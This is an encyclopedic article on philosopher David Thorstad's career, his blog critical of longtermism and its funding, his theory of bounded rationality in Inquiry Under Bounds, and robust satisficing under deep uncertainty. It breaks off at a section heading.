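# David Thorstad's academic career and the research behind the blog Reflective Altruism

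## Thorstad's career and the Global Priorities Institute

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who writes the blog Reflective Altruism. Most of the blog is critical of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. His main target is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in strong forms, the most important one. He argues mainly against the strong forms.

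An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Longtermists often apply expected value to existential risk. In an interview that Jacob Haimes recorded for the podcast Into AI Safety on 11 October 2025, Thorstad explained that if the future could hold 10⁴⁰ people, then an act with a one in 10²⁰ chance of bringing that future about is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation. No charity could do nearly as much good for people alive today. Thorstad is sympathetic to expected value as a guide to choice, so the disagreement is mostly about the estimates used to calculate it: how likely a catastrophe is, how long the future would last if we avoided it, and how much anyone can do about either.

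### From Haverford to Vanderbilt

Thorstad received a BA in philosophy and mathematics from Haverford College in 2012, taught high-school mathematics in Massachusetts for a year, and completed a PhD in philosophy at Harvard in May 2020. While at Harvard, Thorstad spent long periods elsewhere, including a summer in 2019 as a visiting fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Thorstad returned to the institute as a postdoctoral research fellow from July 2020 to August 2023. On the CV that supplies these dates, Thorstad also lists an unpaid junior research fellowship at Kellogg College, Oxford, over nearly the same period. Thorstad became an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt in August 2023.

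Thorstad still seems to be an assistant professor. Thorstad was untenured in October 2025 and gave this as the reason for not commenting to Haimes on a compact that the Trump administration had proposed to Vanderbilt. In April 2026 the university's page still listed Thorstad as an assistant professor. However, the biography there stops at the Oxford fellowship, so the university evidently updates the page slowly, and a promotion later in 2026 might not appear there at once.

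In an *APA Member Interview* published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in October 2020, three months into the Oxford post, Thorstad described working on bounded rationality, the study of what rationality requires of agents with limited abilities, time and information, and on the norms that govern inquiry, such as when to gather more evidence. The main project was a book manuscript on bounded rationality, evidently the later *Inquiry Under Bounds*. Longtermism, which Thorstad had not trained in, came up only later in the interview, when Thorstad gave the question of whether altruists should aim at the long-run future as an example of something philosophers ought to study more.

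This fits what Thorstad told Haimes five years later about the work on longtermism: "it was mostly a job." Working on the subject was part of the postdoc, but Thorstad continued afterwards because longtermism has a lot of influence and it is important to get such ideas right.

According to the CV, Thorstad spoke at an Oxford workshop on longtermism in March 2019, more than a year before the postdoc. The talk was about pure time preference, the practice of giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Three talks on "Heuristics and longtermism" followed in Oxford in June and July, one of them at the Global Priorities Institute. Thorstad was therefore interested in the subject before the postdoc, but not obviously before having contact with Oxford. The main point of the later account, that a place and its research programme drew Thorstad into the subject, is still consistent with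 this record.

### What the institute was for

The Global Priorities Institute opened in January 2018. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, gave it a seed grant of £2 million, and two private donors promised another £2 million. These figures come from the reference entry *Global Priorities Institute* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

In its account of its history, the Global Priorities Institute described its mission as work on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, where "good" is impartial and nobody's welfare counts for more because of who they are. It also wanted other academics to take up these questions. The staff were at first philosophers and economists, and psychologists joined later. Longtermism was officially one of the open questions, and fellows did not have to accept any doctrine, but the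 institute was not neutral. Its founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, wrote "The Case for Strong Longtermism" with William MacAskill, who was also on the staff. The paper is a leading statement of the view that Thorstad attacks.

Greaves led the institute until 2022. The next director was Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt put decision-making under uncertainty first on the list of priorities and drew on past experience to explain why. Vivalt had once tried to work out which development programmes were best by pooling the evidence on bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, and had found that the results varied a great deal from study to study. Vivalt reasoned that if effects are that hard to predict in a well-studied field, they should be even harder to predict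 elsewhere. Thorstad had by then written two papers on this kind of problem with Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher at the institute.

Much of the institute's research circulated as working papers, which anyone could read before a journal accepted them. Some of these papers were later published in journals. Outside scholars could also publish in the series. The institute's final list of publications includes seven papers that Thorstad wrote or co-wrote, and journals had accepted five of them by then. Five of the seven argue against longtermism or against claims about artificial intelligence that support it, and they appear on the same list as the paper by Greaves and MacAskill.

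Thorstad first presented these drafts at the institute's workshops. The institute held 20 in all, and Thorstad helped organise eight of its Oxford workshops on global priorities research, from the fifth in 2020 to the twelfth in 2023. Thorstad presented "The scope of longtermism" at the seventh workshop, in June 2021, and "High risk, low reward" at the ninth and tenth, in March and June 2022. "High risk, low reward" argues that a high level of existential risk makes efforts to reduce it less valuable, and was published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023. Thorstad also ran a reading group on the scope of longtermism with Greaves and Christian Tarsney in 2021, and one on critiques of effective altruism with Jacob Barrett in 2023. Thorstad's colleagues at the institute included well-informed opponents of these criticisms of longtermism.

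The institute closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its public notice. Vivalt had already left, and Adam Bales was acting director. Around the time of that handover, the outgoing director acknowledged that money was less freely available than it had been. Tighter funding may have contributed to the closure, but the remark is far from enough to explain it. In the same message, the director attributed at least one cut, to a fellowship programme, mainly to the demands on researchers' time.

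The institute named no successor, although its website can give the impression that it is still going in some form. Readers can sign up there for news of "any future research endeavours" that continue the mission, and the institute predicts that a community of interested researchers will pursue many of the same questions. Thorstad had left the staff two years before the institute closed, though he kept an honorary tie as a senior research associate after moving to Vanderbilt.

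### Editing a book with the other side

Thorstad continued to work with Greaves after his Oxford job ended. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited *Essays on Longtermism*, a 608-page collection published by Oxford University Press and free to read online. They organised the book around four groups of questions: whether to accept some version of longtermism, how far anyone can predict and control the far future, which priorities would follow, and what the view would mean for political and legal institutions. They invited both supporters and critics to contribute. The collection includes "The Case for Strong Longtermism" and a chapter by the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that, in standard population models, reducing the risk of extinction is not uniquely cost-effective.

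Editors need not agree with everything in a volume, and Thorstad remained as critical of longtermism as before. By the time the volume came out, his book against longtermism, *Beyond Longtermism*, was in preparation. The volume does show that he and Greaves had a working relationship. She was willing to edit a major collection on longtermism with one of its more persistent critics, and he thought the subject was worth several years of editorial work.

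### The blog

Thorstad started the blog in late 2022, while still at Oxford, under the name Ineffective Altruism. In *Blog update*, a post of 14 May 2023 for readers of the EA Forum, Thorstad (2023) explained why the blog was being renamed Reflective Altruism. The old name sounded harsher than Thorstad had meant, it misled readers about how serious the contents were, and other people had already used it online for things Thorstad did not want to be associated with. The blog's stated aim, to use academic research to drive positive change in and around the effective altruism movement, has stayed much the same.

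In that update, Thorstad also listed areas of common ground, including consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences), expected value maximisation, and the use of science and evidence to solve global problems. Even so, Thorstad told a reader who wanted every post copied to the forum, "I'm not an effective altruist", and preferred to keep some distance from the forum's readers.

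The blog runs in series, several of which go through one of Thorstad's papers step by step. Thorstad first planned to publish two or three short posts a week, but readers wanted fewer, longer ones, so he moved to a weekly post, often of 3,000 to 5,000 words. Thorstad (2024), in *Blog update*, reported cutting back further to one post every two weeks because the new job left too little time to keep up the quality. The blog was still active at the start of 2026, when an unofficial account on the EA Forum reposted the twentieth part of the series "Exaggerating the risks" on 1 January.

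### Who paid

Thorstad has been open about money. In the interview with Haimes, Thorstad said that the funding for the Oxford postdoc came primarily from effective altruists, and mentioned grants from Open Philanthropy as well. The CV has more detail on smaller sums from the Oxford years:

| Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2022 | $40,000 | Event, with Charlotte Siegmann |
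| John Fell Fund, University of Oxford | 2022 | £10,000 | Workshop on inquiry |
| Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | 2023 | $24,460 | Summer diversity programme |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | £20,000 | Event, with Bridget Williams |
| Manifund | 2023 | $2,000 | Blog and related outreach |

Most of this funding went on events for other people, and only the last and smallest grant was for the blog. Thorstad requested $1,000 for it through Manifund, an online platform where donors choose projects to support. The money was to cover two years of web hosting, Twitter fees and text-to-speech software, with no salary. Thorstad acknowledged in the application that "I might be among the worst people ever born" in the eyes of anyone who thinks that existential risk is very high in the near term.

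Austin Chen of Manifund gave $2,000 within twelve hours. Chen had many disagreements with the blog but thought that it helped to keep longtermist causes honest, and liked the fact that Thorstad responded to feedback. (Chen then wondered whether $1,000 would have been enough.)

In the 2024 update, Thorstad thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Silicon Valley, for a later grant that supported "What power-seeking theorems do not show", a paper criticizing a leading argument for existential risk from AI. In October 2025, Thorstad told Haimes about also having a grant from the fund at that time.

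Thorstad thinks that money distorts research, and told Haimes that when very large funders enter a small academic field, people in it start saying what the funders want to hear. Thorstad's own career is a poor example of this effect. Thorstad started both the critical papers and the blog while drawing a salary paid mostly by effective altruist donors. Within months, the blog was covering press reports of sexual misconduct in the movement and the controversy over an old email by Nick Bostrom, who directed another Oxford institute.

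Donors can also influence criticism more subtly, by choosing which critics to fund while leaving their conclusions alone, and this is harder to rule out. They might be expected to prefer a critic like Thorstad, who is courteous, technically able, and in agreement with them on much of the underlying moral theory. One person's grants cannot show whether somebody who rejected consequentialism altogether would have been as welcome.

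Academic publishing creates pressure in the opposite direction, towards stronger criticism of longtermism, which discussions of funding tend to miss. An assistant professor needs publications, and in comments on the EA Forum Thorstad has described philosophy journals as considerably more hostile to longtermism than Thorstad's own papers. One referee complained that the introduction to "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" was too mild, and Thorstad strengthened the wording. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected the paper on power-seeking partly for fear that even a critical article might legitimise the arguments it criticised.

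## Bounded rationality and the book Inquiry Under Bounds

Most of Thorstad's research is on bounded rationality. It starts from a distinction that Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, drew in the 1970s. Substantive rationality concerns the attitudes a person ends up with, such as beliefs, preferences and intentions. Procedural rationality concerns the inquiry that led to them, including what evidence the person gathered, for how long, and by what method. Simon had come to the subject by studying managers, and he wanted theorists to pay more attention to procedures. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 1)*, a post on The Brains Blog, Thorstad concluded that if Simon was right, anyone who studies human rationality needs an account of how limited agents should inquire.

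Thorstad (2024) tried to supply one in *Inquiry Under Bounds*. In *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, on the Blog of the APA, Thorstad recalled having been "confidently and firmly Bayesian about all matters" before meeting this literature. Bayesians hold, roughly, that rational people's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change in a fixed way with new evidence. Thorstad then lost faith in most of Bayesianism, but reported slowly regaining it.

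### The Standard Picture

In the book, Thorstad argues against what the philosopher Edward Stein called the Standard Picture, the view that rationality is only a matter of consistency and coherence. On this view, beliefs must not contradict one another, degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, and preferences must fit together, so that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In the mid-twentieth century, many theorists thought that people more or less met these standards. Psychologists then found systematic failures. People neglect how common a thing is when they judge whether they are looking at one, rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone, and change their choices when the same problem is worded differently.

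One reaction is to conclude that people are irrational, and another is to blame the theory. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)*, also on The Brains Blog, Thorstad recommended sometimes blaming the theory, because the Standard Picture takes no account of what kind of mind an agent has. Under it, toddlers and toads face the same requirements as adults. People don't think about physical action this way, since what a person's body can do affects what they ought to do.

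Thorstad's alternative, taken largely from cognitive science, has five points:

1. Bounds matter. Limited mental abilities, and the cost of using them, affect how it is rational to think.
2. Theorists should focus on processes of inquiry at least as much as on the attitudes that come out of them.
3. Rational people often use heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information.
4. Rationality is ecological, meaning that a method can be rational in one environment and irrational in another.
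5. Many apparent irrationalities result from rational inquiry, and a good theory should show which ones and why. Thorstad calls this programme vindicatory epistemology.

The claim about heuristics needs the most defence, and Thorstad gave three reasons for it in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*. First, more effort usually improves accuracy, but often by so little that a quick rule strikes a better balance between effort and accuracy. Second, some methods are beyond our abilities, and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Third, a simple rule is sometimes more accurate even when effort doesn't matter, because a complicated rule can fit accidents in past cases and then predict new cases badly.

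### What makes an inquiry rational

These five points leave open what makes one way of inquiring better than another, so they are not yet a theory. Thorstad's answer is what he calls the reason-responsive consequentialist view, which he set out in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)* on The Brains Blog.

Thorstad treats inquiry as an act and judges it as a consequentialist judges any other. An inquiry is right if and only if it is the best one available, and its value depends on the good it promotes. An inquiry is rational if and only if it is right and the agent carries it out in response to the reasons that make it right. Someone who finds the best method by luck, or uses it for a bad reason, inquires rightly but not rationally.

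Thorstad thinks that which reasons count depends on the agent's evidence. One version of this view ranks possible inquiries by their expected value, using probabilities based on the agent's total evidence. He thinks both truth and practical benefits matter in inquiry, so the value can include health, money, knowledge and understanding. He rejects the view that people should do whatever would in fact turn out best, because they often cannot know what that is. He also rejects the view that they should do whatever they believe would be best, because the belief may be foolish.

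Suppose Mira is looking for a flat. Each flat is worth between 0 and 100 points to her, with every value equally likely. Each viewing takes time worth 2 points to her, and she can go back to any flat she has seen. If the best flat so far is worth *x*, one more viewing improves on it by (100 − *x*)²/200 points on average. At *x* = 60 that is 8 points, so she should keep looking. At *x* = 80 it is exactly 2 points, and above 80 it is less than the time is worth.

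Mira should therefore take the first flat worth 80 or more. On average, she will view five flats and take one worth 90, for a net gain of 80 after subtracting 10 points for the viewings. If she viewed all fifty flats on the market, the best would be worth 98 on average, but the viewings would subtract 100 points and leave her worse off than if she had never searched. Suppose she takes the fourth flat, worth 84, while one worth 97 is empty two streets away. Her search was rational even though it did not find the best flat available. If each viewing had subtracted only half a point, the threshold would have been 90, and taking the flat worth 84 would have been too hasty.

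The example also shows why the other conditions are there. Mira had no evidence about the empty flat, so she had no reason to go there first. If she had stopped at the fourth flat only because four is her lucky number, she would have done the right thing irrationally. (Simon called settling for a good enough option satisficing, a word that has since acquired several meanings.)

### Rational inquiry, irrational belief

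Thorstad combines this with what he calls level separation: a verdict on an inquiry is not a verdict on the resulting belief, or vice versa. Two cases from his handout for *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* ("zetetic" means concerned with inquiry) show how the two verdicts can differ. Gertrude, who runs security for a shop, has seventeen hours of footage of a suspected thief. After one hour she has overwhelming evidence of theft, but she watches the other sixteen before making up her mind. Her belief is well supported, but her inquiry wastes sixteen hours. Shoshanna is mildly curious whether Mainz is bigger than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts that come to mind all favour Mainz, so she stops there and believes Mainz is bigger. In the story, Lübeck is slightly bigger, and everything she knows, taken together, supports Lübeck. Her inquiry was sensible, perhaps even too thorough for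 so small a question, but her evidence does not support her belief.

Simon held that a belief is rational if the process that produced it is, so Shoshanna's belief would count as rational. Thorstad holds that her inquiry was rational but the belief it produced was not. He separates the two partly because judging beliefs by their consequences would mean giving up much of traditional epistemology, including the principle that people should believe what their evidence supports.

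This makes the book less hostile to the Standard Picture than it first appears. In the dissertation, Thorstad proposed that it is often better to blame the theory. Later, in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* on The Brains Blog, Thorstad said the book had not argued against any Standard Picture requirement on attitudes, and instead blamed theorists for dwelling on irrational attitudes and neglecting the processes behind them. A defender of coherence could accept nearly all of this and reply that the subject had always been attitudes.

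The change of emphasis still matters in practice. Poverty brings a stream of urgent problems, and it is rational to give them most of one's limited attention, which leaves less for other decisions. Thorstad's character Emilio, for example, wrongly judges that a payday loan is a bargain. His judgement is irrational, but he could have avoided it only by neglecting something more pressing. Changing his circumstances would help him more than teaching him about interest rates.

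### Three arguments for the theory

*Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, on The Brains Blog, summarises Thorstad's three arguments for the view. Only one of them, about vindicating apparent biases, clearly goes back to his dissertation, also titled *Inquiry Under Bounds* (Thorstad 2020). The dissertation's other two arguments concerned duties to gather evidence and the value of rationality.

The argument from minimal criteria runs as follows:

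1. A good theory of bounded rationality must say how to trade limited resources off against each other, must recommend more thought when more is at stake, and must explain why much stereotyping is irrational even though stereotypes look a lot like useful heuristics.
2. Consequentialists can do all of this. They have exact accounts of stakes and trade-offs, and they can explain the irrationality of stereotyping by the harm it risks.
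3. Rival theories do worse.
4. So the consequentialist view is the best hope for meeting the criteria.

Thorstad contrasts somebody who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine with somebody who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. The inferences have the same form, but a mistake about the woman does far more harm. Rival views include the view that inquiry aims at knowledge. Alexandra Peláez reported in Syndicate's symposium on the book that Thorstad thinks this view gives the wrong trade-offs and cannot explain why people should often settle for less than knowledge. The premise about stereotyping seems too broad for consequentialism to satisfy easily, because people who object to a stereotype even when it is harmless will think that Thorstad has condemned it for the wrong reason.

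The explanatory argument starts from norms of inquiry that many philosophers already accept:

1. People should keep their minds free of junk beliefs, should think about friends with some partiality, and should see some, but not all, of the logical consequences of what they believe.
2. The consequentialist view yields all of these norms, often more precisely than its rivals do.
3. Success in explaining accepted norms is evidence for a theory.
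4. So there is evidence for the consequentialist view.

Junk beliefs waste effort, take up memory and make other things harder to recall. Thorstad uses chess as a model for logic. The rules determine in principle which moves are best, but nobody can work through all the possibilities, so a sensible player calculates only as far as the position and the time available justify.

The vindicatory argument has a simpler structure:

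1. A good theory of bounded rationality should explain how some apparent errors come from rational processes.
2. The consequentialist view supports such explanations where other theories struggle to.
3. So there is a further reason to accept it.

One of the two case studies is anchoring. Someone asked when George Washington was born might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move back a few years at a time as relevant facts come to mind. Each step takes effort and tends to improve the answer by less than the last, so at some point it is rational to stop. The answer will usually be close, but on average it will err towards 1776.

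The other is the Wason selection task. An experimenter lays out cards showing, say, A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The logically correct choice is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. Defenders of this choice treat it as a search for information about which things tend to occur together. To find out whether a rare dish causes a rare illness, it makes more sense to ask the few people who are ill what they ate than to question thousands of healthy people. Turning over the 4 is like asking the people who are ill. This is a good defence of the habit, but less clearly a defence of using it on four cards, where even numbers are not rare and checking the 7 takes little effort.

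Thorstad has applied the same method to artificial intelligence. In "Cognitive bias in large language models", forthcoming in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, he considers studies alleging human-like biases in the systems behind chatbots. The summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their papers, lists three case studies: the effect of background knowledge on the Wason task, availability bias (relying too much on what comes readily to mind) in extracting relations from text, and anchoring in writing code. In each, Thorstad uses strategies developed for defending humans against claims of bias to argue that the evidence is weaker than it looks. He does not claim that the models are free of bias. The subtitle of the 2023 version, which *Large Language Models and Cognitive Science* (2024) cites, included the phrase "anti-Panglossian meliorism", after the character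 in Voltaire who thinks that all is for the best. Findings about the models of 2023 may not hold for current ones, but the method would apply to both.

### Why coherence can be too expensive

Two later papers more directly challenge the idea that rational agents must be coherent. There is a well-known mathematical reason to think coherence and accuracy go together. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. If inaccuracy is measured by squaring each number's distance from the truth (1 if true, 0 if false) and adding the squares, the total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With 0.5 for each, the total would be 0.50 either way, so the coherent probabilities are certain to be more accurate. In general, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens.

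However, this does not tell people how to find the better set, and with thousands of connected beliefs they usually cannot. They can instead choose a way of thinking. In "The Accuracy–Coherence Trade-Off in Cognition" (2024), Thorstad argues that the ways of thinking most likely to make people accurate are often not those most likely to make them coherent. He traces this to two more specific trade-offs, one between coherence and the complexity of an agent's thinking, and the other between coherence and the variety of strategies the agent uses.

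A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.5 to every yes-or-no question about the weather, and to its negation, will never contradict herself. A colleague who uses one rule for rain and another for dry days might give 0.9 to rain and 0.2 to no rain. If it rains, the colleague's inaccuracy, measured by squared error, is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, a tenth of the coherent forecaster's. The colleague could do better still by making her probabilities add up to 1, but checking all her answers against each other takes time that she might use to learn more about the weather.

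"The Complexity–Coherence Trade-Off in Cognition" (2025) develops the point about complexity. Thorstad identifies three dimensions along which agents can feasibly make their thinking more complex, and argues that moving along any of them makes agents more vulnerable to incoherence. Very simple creatures may therefore find it easy to be coherent. If complexity is worth having, it is worth accepting some incoherence to get it.

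In *Accuracy and Coherence*, a summary for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Thorstad compared the trade-off between accuracy and coherence with the trade-off between accuracy and effort, which most theorists take to show that rational thinking cannot be a matter of accuracy alone. By the same reasoning, it cannot be a matter of coherence alone. This counts against theories that tell limited agents to be as coherent as they can, since they might have to give up a good deal of accuracy. It does not refute the claim that perfectly coherent beliefs are an ideal.

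### Deciding how to decide

Mira needed a model of the housing market and some calculation to find her stopping rule, and that took effort too. Perhaps she should first have decided whether the calculation was worth doing. But that decision also takes effort, so she should first have decided how much thought to give it, and so on without end. If a decision is rational only when the agent has first rationally decided how to make it, nobody can make a rational decision.

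In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) addressed both this regress and the problem of rational irrationality, in which it sometimes seems rational to deliberate in a way that leads to an irrational act. His solution to both is level separation. Mira's search is rational if her rule is the best one available and she follows it for the right reasons. She need not also have inquired into which rule to use, because that inquiry would take time and effort of its own, and often the rational course is not to begin it. Likewise, if a good quick rule leads her to turn down a flat that her total evidence favoured, her choice was irrational even though her deliberation was rational.

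The solution assumes that people can respond to the reasons for a rule without reasoning about them. This is plausible for habits shaped by experience, but it is harder to say what it means for a rule someone has just adopted. Thorstad himself points out that people often cannot tell by introspection which heuristic they are using.

### Objections

Philosophers have discussed the book in at least two symposia. The one in *Philosophical Studies* has contributions from Sara Aronowitz, José Luis Bermúdez and InJoon Seo, and Julia Staffel, with a reply by Thorstad. Staffel (2026), in *On the Relationship between Attitude and Process Norms*, examined the connection that level separation denies. Without level separation, Thorstad would lose both his answer to the regress and his way of reconciling his view with traditional epistemology. His reply also addresses the idea that inquiry has standards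 built into its nature, which Peláez pressed in the Syndicate symposium.

Peláez pointed out that investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but that people can still do it well or badly, by weighing counterevidence or ignoring it. These seem to be standards that belong to inquiry as such, whereas Thorstad denies that there are any distinctively epistemic norms of inquiry. Thorstad replied that someone could accept his theory and also hold that inquiries can be good or bad as inquiries, because that is a claim about value and not about how anyone should inquire. He does not hold this view himself. His reply is consistent, but it allows most of what Peláez wanted. They still disagree about whether a careful investigation of a worthless question should be called rational in any important sense.

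Z Quanbeck's objection in the same symposium is more serious. On Thorstad's theory, an inquiry is rational only if it is the best one available, counting everything of value. Reading celebrity gossip rarely meets that standard, and neither does most of what people spend their time finding out. So even if anchoring gives decent answers for little effort, it may not be rational in this sense, because the person might have had something much better to think about. Quanbeck proposed adding less demanding kinds of rationality, so that a reliable inquiry into a trivial question could at least be epistemically rational.

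Thorstad answered that extra kinds of rationality would make matters worse, since each would bring its own demands. The philosopher Derek Parfit ate cold meals and read while brushing his teeth, and purely epistemic rationality might require the same of everybody. Thorstad would "rather eat a good meal and brush my teeth in peace." He also noted that any theory that tells people to do what they have most reason to do is hard to comply with, and that trivial inquiries may deserve condemnation. (His example of people who misjudge what is worth inquiring into was the longtermists he met at Oxford.)

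This defends the theory better than it defends the vindicatory argument. If most inquiries fall short of the best, then most are irrational by Thorstad's definition, including many of those he set out to vindicate. He suggested letting rationality come in degrees, so that a good inquiry is fairly rational even if a better one was available. The vindications would then support only the weaker claim that people who anchor, or who turn over the wrong card, are doing reasonably well.

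## Choosing policies when probabilities are unknown

Mira could calculate when to stop looking for a flat because she knew how likely a flat was to be worth any given amount. A government planning for the next century often doesn't have such probabilities. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the evidence is too poor to support a single probability distribution over outcomes. They may be able to list possible futures but not rank them by likelihood, or they may know only that they can't list them.

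Engineers and policy analysts have developed methods for choosing policies when probabilities are unknown, and founded a professional society for the subject in December 2015. Many of these analysts favour robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that does well enough across the widest range of plausible futures or probability assignments. Philosophers had paid little attention to this rule when Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) asked whether it is defensible in *Tough enough?*, which first circulated in 2020 before appearing in *Synthese*.

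They concentrated on Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed around 2000 at RAND, an American research organisation. While older scenario planning used two or three imagined futures, Lempert's team used computers to generate many and looked for policies that performed reasonably well in most of them.

### A climate policy and 1,611 combinations

The paper's main example is a climate study. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy as well as taxing carbon. They proceeded in six steps:

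1. They built a model in which simulated businesses choose between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The businesses learn from each other's experience, and a technology can become cheaper as more of them use it.
2. They defined three policies. One was a carbon tax that starts at $100 a ton and rises by 5% a year. Another was a subsidy of 40% of the cost of low-emission technology, which ends if the technology wins half the market or fails to win a fifth within 15 years. The third combined the two.
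3. They narrowed down the model's parameters, of which there were over 40. They kept only combinations that fitted data on energy use and emissions in 1995 and did not make new technology spread faster than it ever had. A computer search found 1,611 such combinations.
4. They picked out five parameters to vary and held the others at their average values. The five were how much cheaper low-emission technology gets with use, how much businesses learn from each other, how much their preferences differ, how much they dislike risk, and how much damage climate change does.
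5. They scored each policy by its regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy in the same future. If the combined policy produces 90 and the tax 88, the tax has a regret of 2. The result here was the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045.
6. They searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for counterexamples.

The tax alone did best where businesses were similar, learned little from each other, and saved little from wider adoption. Elsewhere the combined policy usually did better, because the subsidy attracted early adopters whose experience helped everyone else. The subsidy alone was never a viable policy. The search for counterexamples found only a few more cases that favoured the tax, such as those with no learning.

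Robalino and Lempert calculated what odds would make a policymaker prefer each policy, rather than estimating how likely each kind of economy was. They found that odds of about one to two that the wider benefits of early adoption were important would justify the combined policy. They admitted that their model of learning was almost certainly a poor picture of how real businesses share information.

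### Rules that let one or two probability functions decide

Analysts can test a policy against a range of futures, as in the climate study, or against a range of probability functions, each of which assigns an exact probability to every outcome. Mogensen and Thorstad mostly discuss the second kind of test. They model the beliefs of someone without precise probabilities as a set of probability functions, called a representor. Philosophers often compare a representor to a committee whose members all have exact opinions but disagree with each other.

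Suppose a representor contains 100 functions that all count equally, and that two policies have these expected utilities (expected values, with utility as the measure of how good an outcome is):

| | 10 optimistic functions | 80 moderate functions | 10 pessimistic functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| Policy B | 91 | 30 | 11 |

Policy B is slightly better at the extremes and much worse in between. Most people would choose A, but the standard rules either choose B or allow it:

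| Rule | What to choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | The option with the highest expected utility on one's best-guess function | B, if the guess is optimistic or pessimistic |
| Liberal | Any option that is best on at least one function | A or B |
| Maximal | Any option, unless another is better on every function | A or B |
| MaxMinEU | The option whose lowest expected utility is highest | B |
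| HurwiczEU | The option with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities | B |

The philosopher John Broome recommends the best-guess rule for climate policy. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a policy can be best on somebody's guess and catastrophic on other probability functions that the evidence allows just as well. They make a similar complaint about the other rules. Under Liberal and Maximal, a single function is enough to make B permissible, however badly B does on the rest. MaxMinEU uses only one function for each policy, and HurwiczEU uses two. Requiring a policy to be best on every function would not help, because neither A nor B would then be permissible.

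This complaint is most convincing when little is at stake at the extremes, as in the table. If the pessimistic functions made human extinction likely under A but only a recession likely under B, many people would want to base the choice on those ten functions.

### Counting functions without probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad state the robust satisficing rule as follows. Let *R* be the representor, and let *μ* measure the size of its parts. For each option *o*, let *S*ₒ be the set of functions in *R* on which the expected utility of *o* is satisfactory. An option is permissible if and only if no other option has a larger *μ*(*S*ₒ). If 50 is satisfactory in the example, *μ*(*S*ₒ) is 90 for A and 10 for B, which is satisfactory only on the optimistic functions, so the rule selects A.

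An obvious objection is that saying a policy does well on "more" functions requires a way to weigh sets of functions against each other, which looks like assigning probabilities to the functions. That would bring back the precise probabilities the analysts wanted to avoid. For example, suppose someone gives equal weight to a function on which the chance of a flood is 10% and one on which it is 30%. If the weights are probabilities, that person's overall probability of a flood is 20%, and they could use it to maximise expected utility.

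The rule's history makes this worse, because Lempert has described it as inspired by the domain criterion of Martin Starr, who explicitly treated every probability assignment as equally probable.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer that *μ* is not a probability measure, because the representor is not a sample space. A sample space is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is realised, like the six faces of a die. They draw on a view of imprecise belief, defended by the philosopher James Joyce, on which the right response to poor evidence is the imprecise state as a whole, and no function in the representor is the correct one. *μ* therefore cannot measure the probability that a particular function is correct.

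They admit that this reply has limits. Readers may suspect that the measure appeals to them only because they are tacitly treating it as a probability. Analysts often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that one of the functions is correct. Most applications of Robust Decision Making count futures, and exactly one future will come true, so the reply does not help there. For example, it would not help someone who counted how many of the 1,611 combinations favoured each climate policy.

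The reply also leaves open which measure to use, and an analyst who has no grounds for choosing a probability may have no better grounds for choosing a measure. The choice can change which policy wins. Suppose that the functions in a representor put the chance of severe warming anywhere from 1% to 25%, and that one policy is satisfactory if the chance is below 10% and its rival if it is above. If every percentage point counts equally, the rival is satisfactory over about 62% of the range and the first policy over about 38%. If every doubling of the chance counts equally, those shares become about 28% and 72%.

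### Three meanings of satisficing

The word "satisficing" causes some confusion here. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes two largely unconnected literatures on the concept, and Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish three uses of the word.

For Simon, satisficing is a way of searching, as when Mira takes the first flat that is good enough. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the word more broadly, to mean relying on heuristics instead of optimising. The philosopher Michael Slote uses it for the view that it can be right to knowingly choose less than the best, even when the best would take no more effort. For example, a seller might accept a good price for a house even though they could easily get a higher one.

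Simon's main reason for satisficing, that search takes effort, does not support robust satisficing, which compares options that are already known. It may well support other parts of Robust Decision Making, such as working with 1,611 combinations when the full range is unmanageable. Robust satisficing also still involves maximising, since people who follow it maximise the measure of functions on which they do well enough. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is harmless, because one can describe many ordinary heuristics as maximising something.

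Slote also considers cases where all the options are known, but thinks it is sufficient to choose one that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as only a necessary condition, so that people can still be required to choose the better of two equally robust policies when it is better in every respect.

### Splitting the vote

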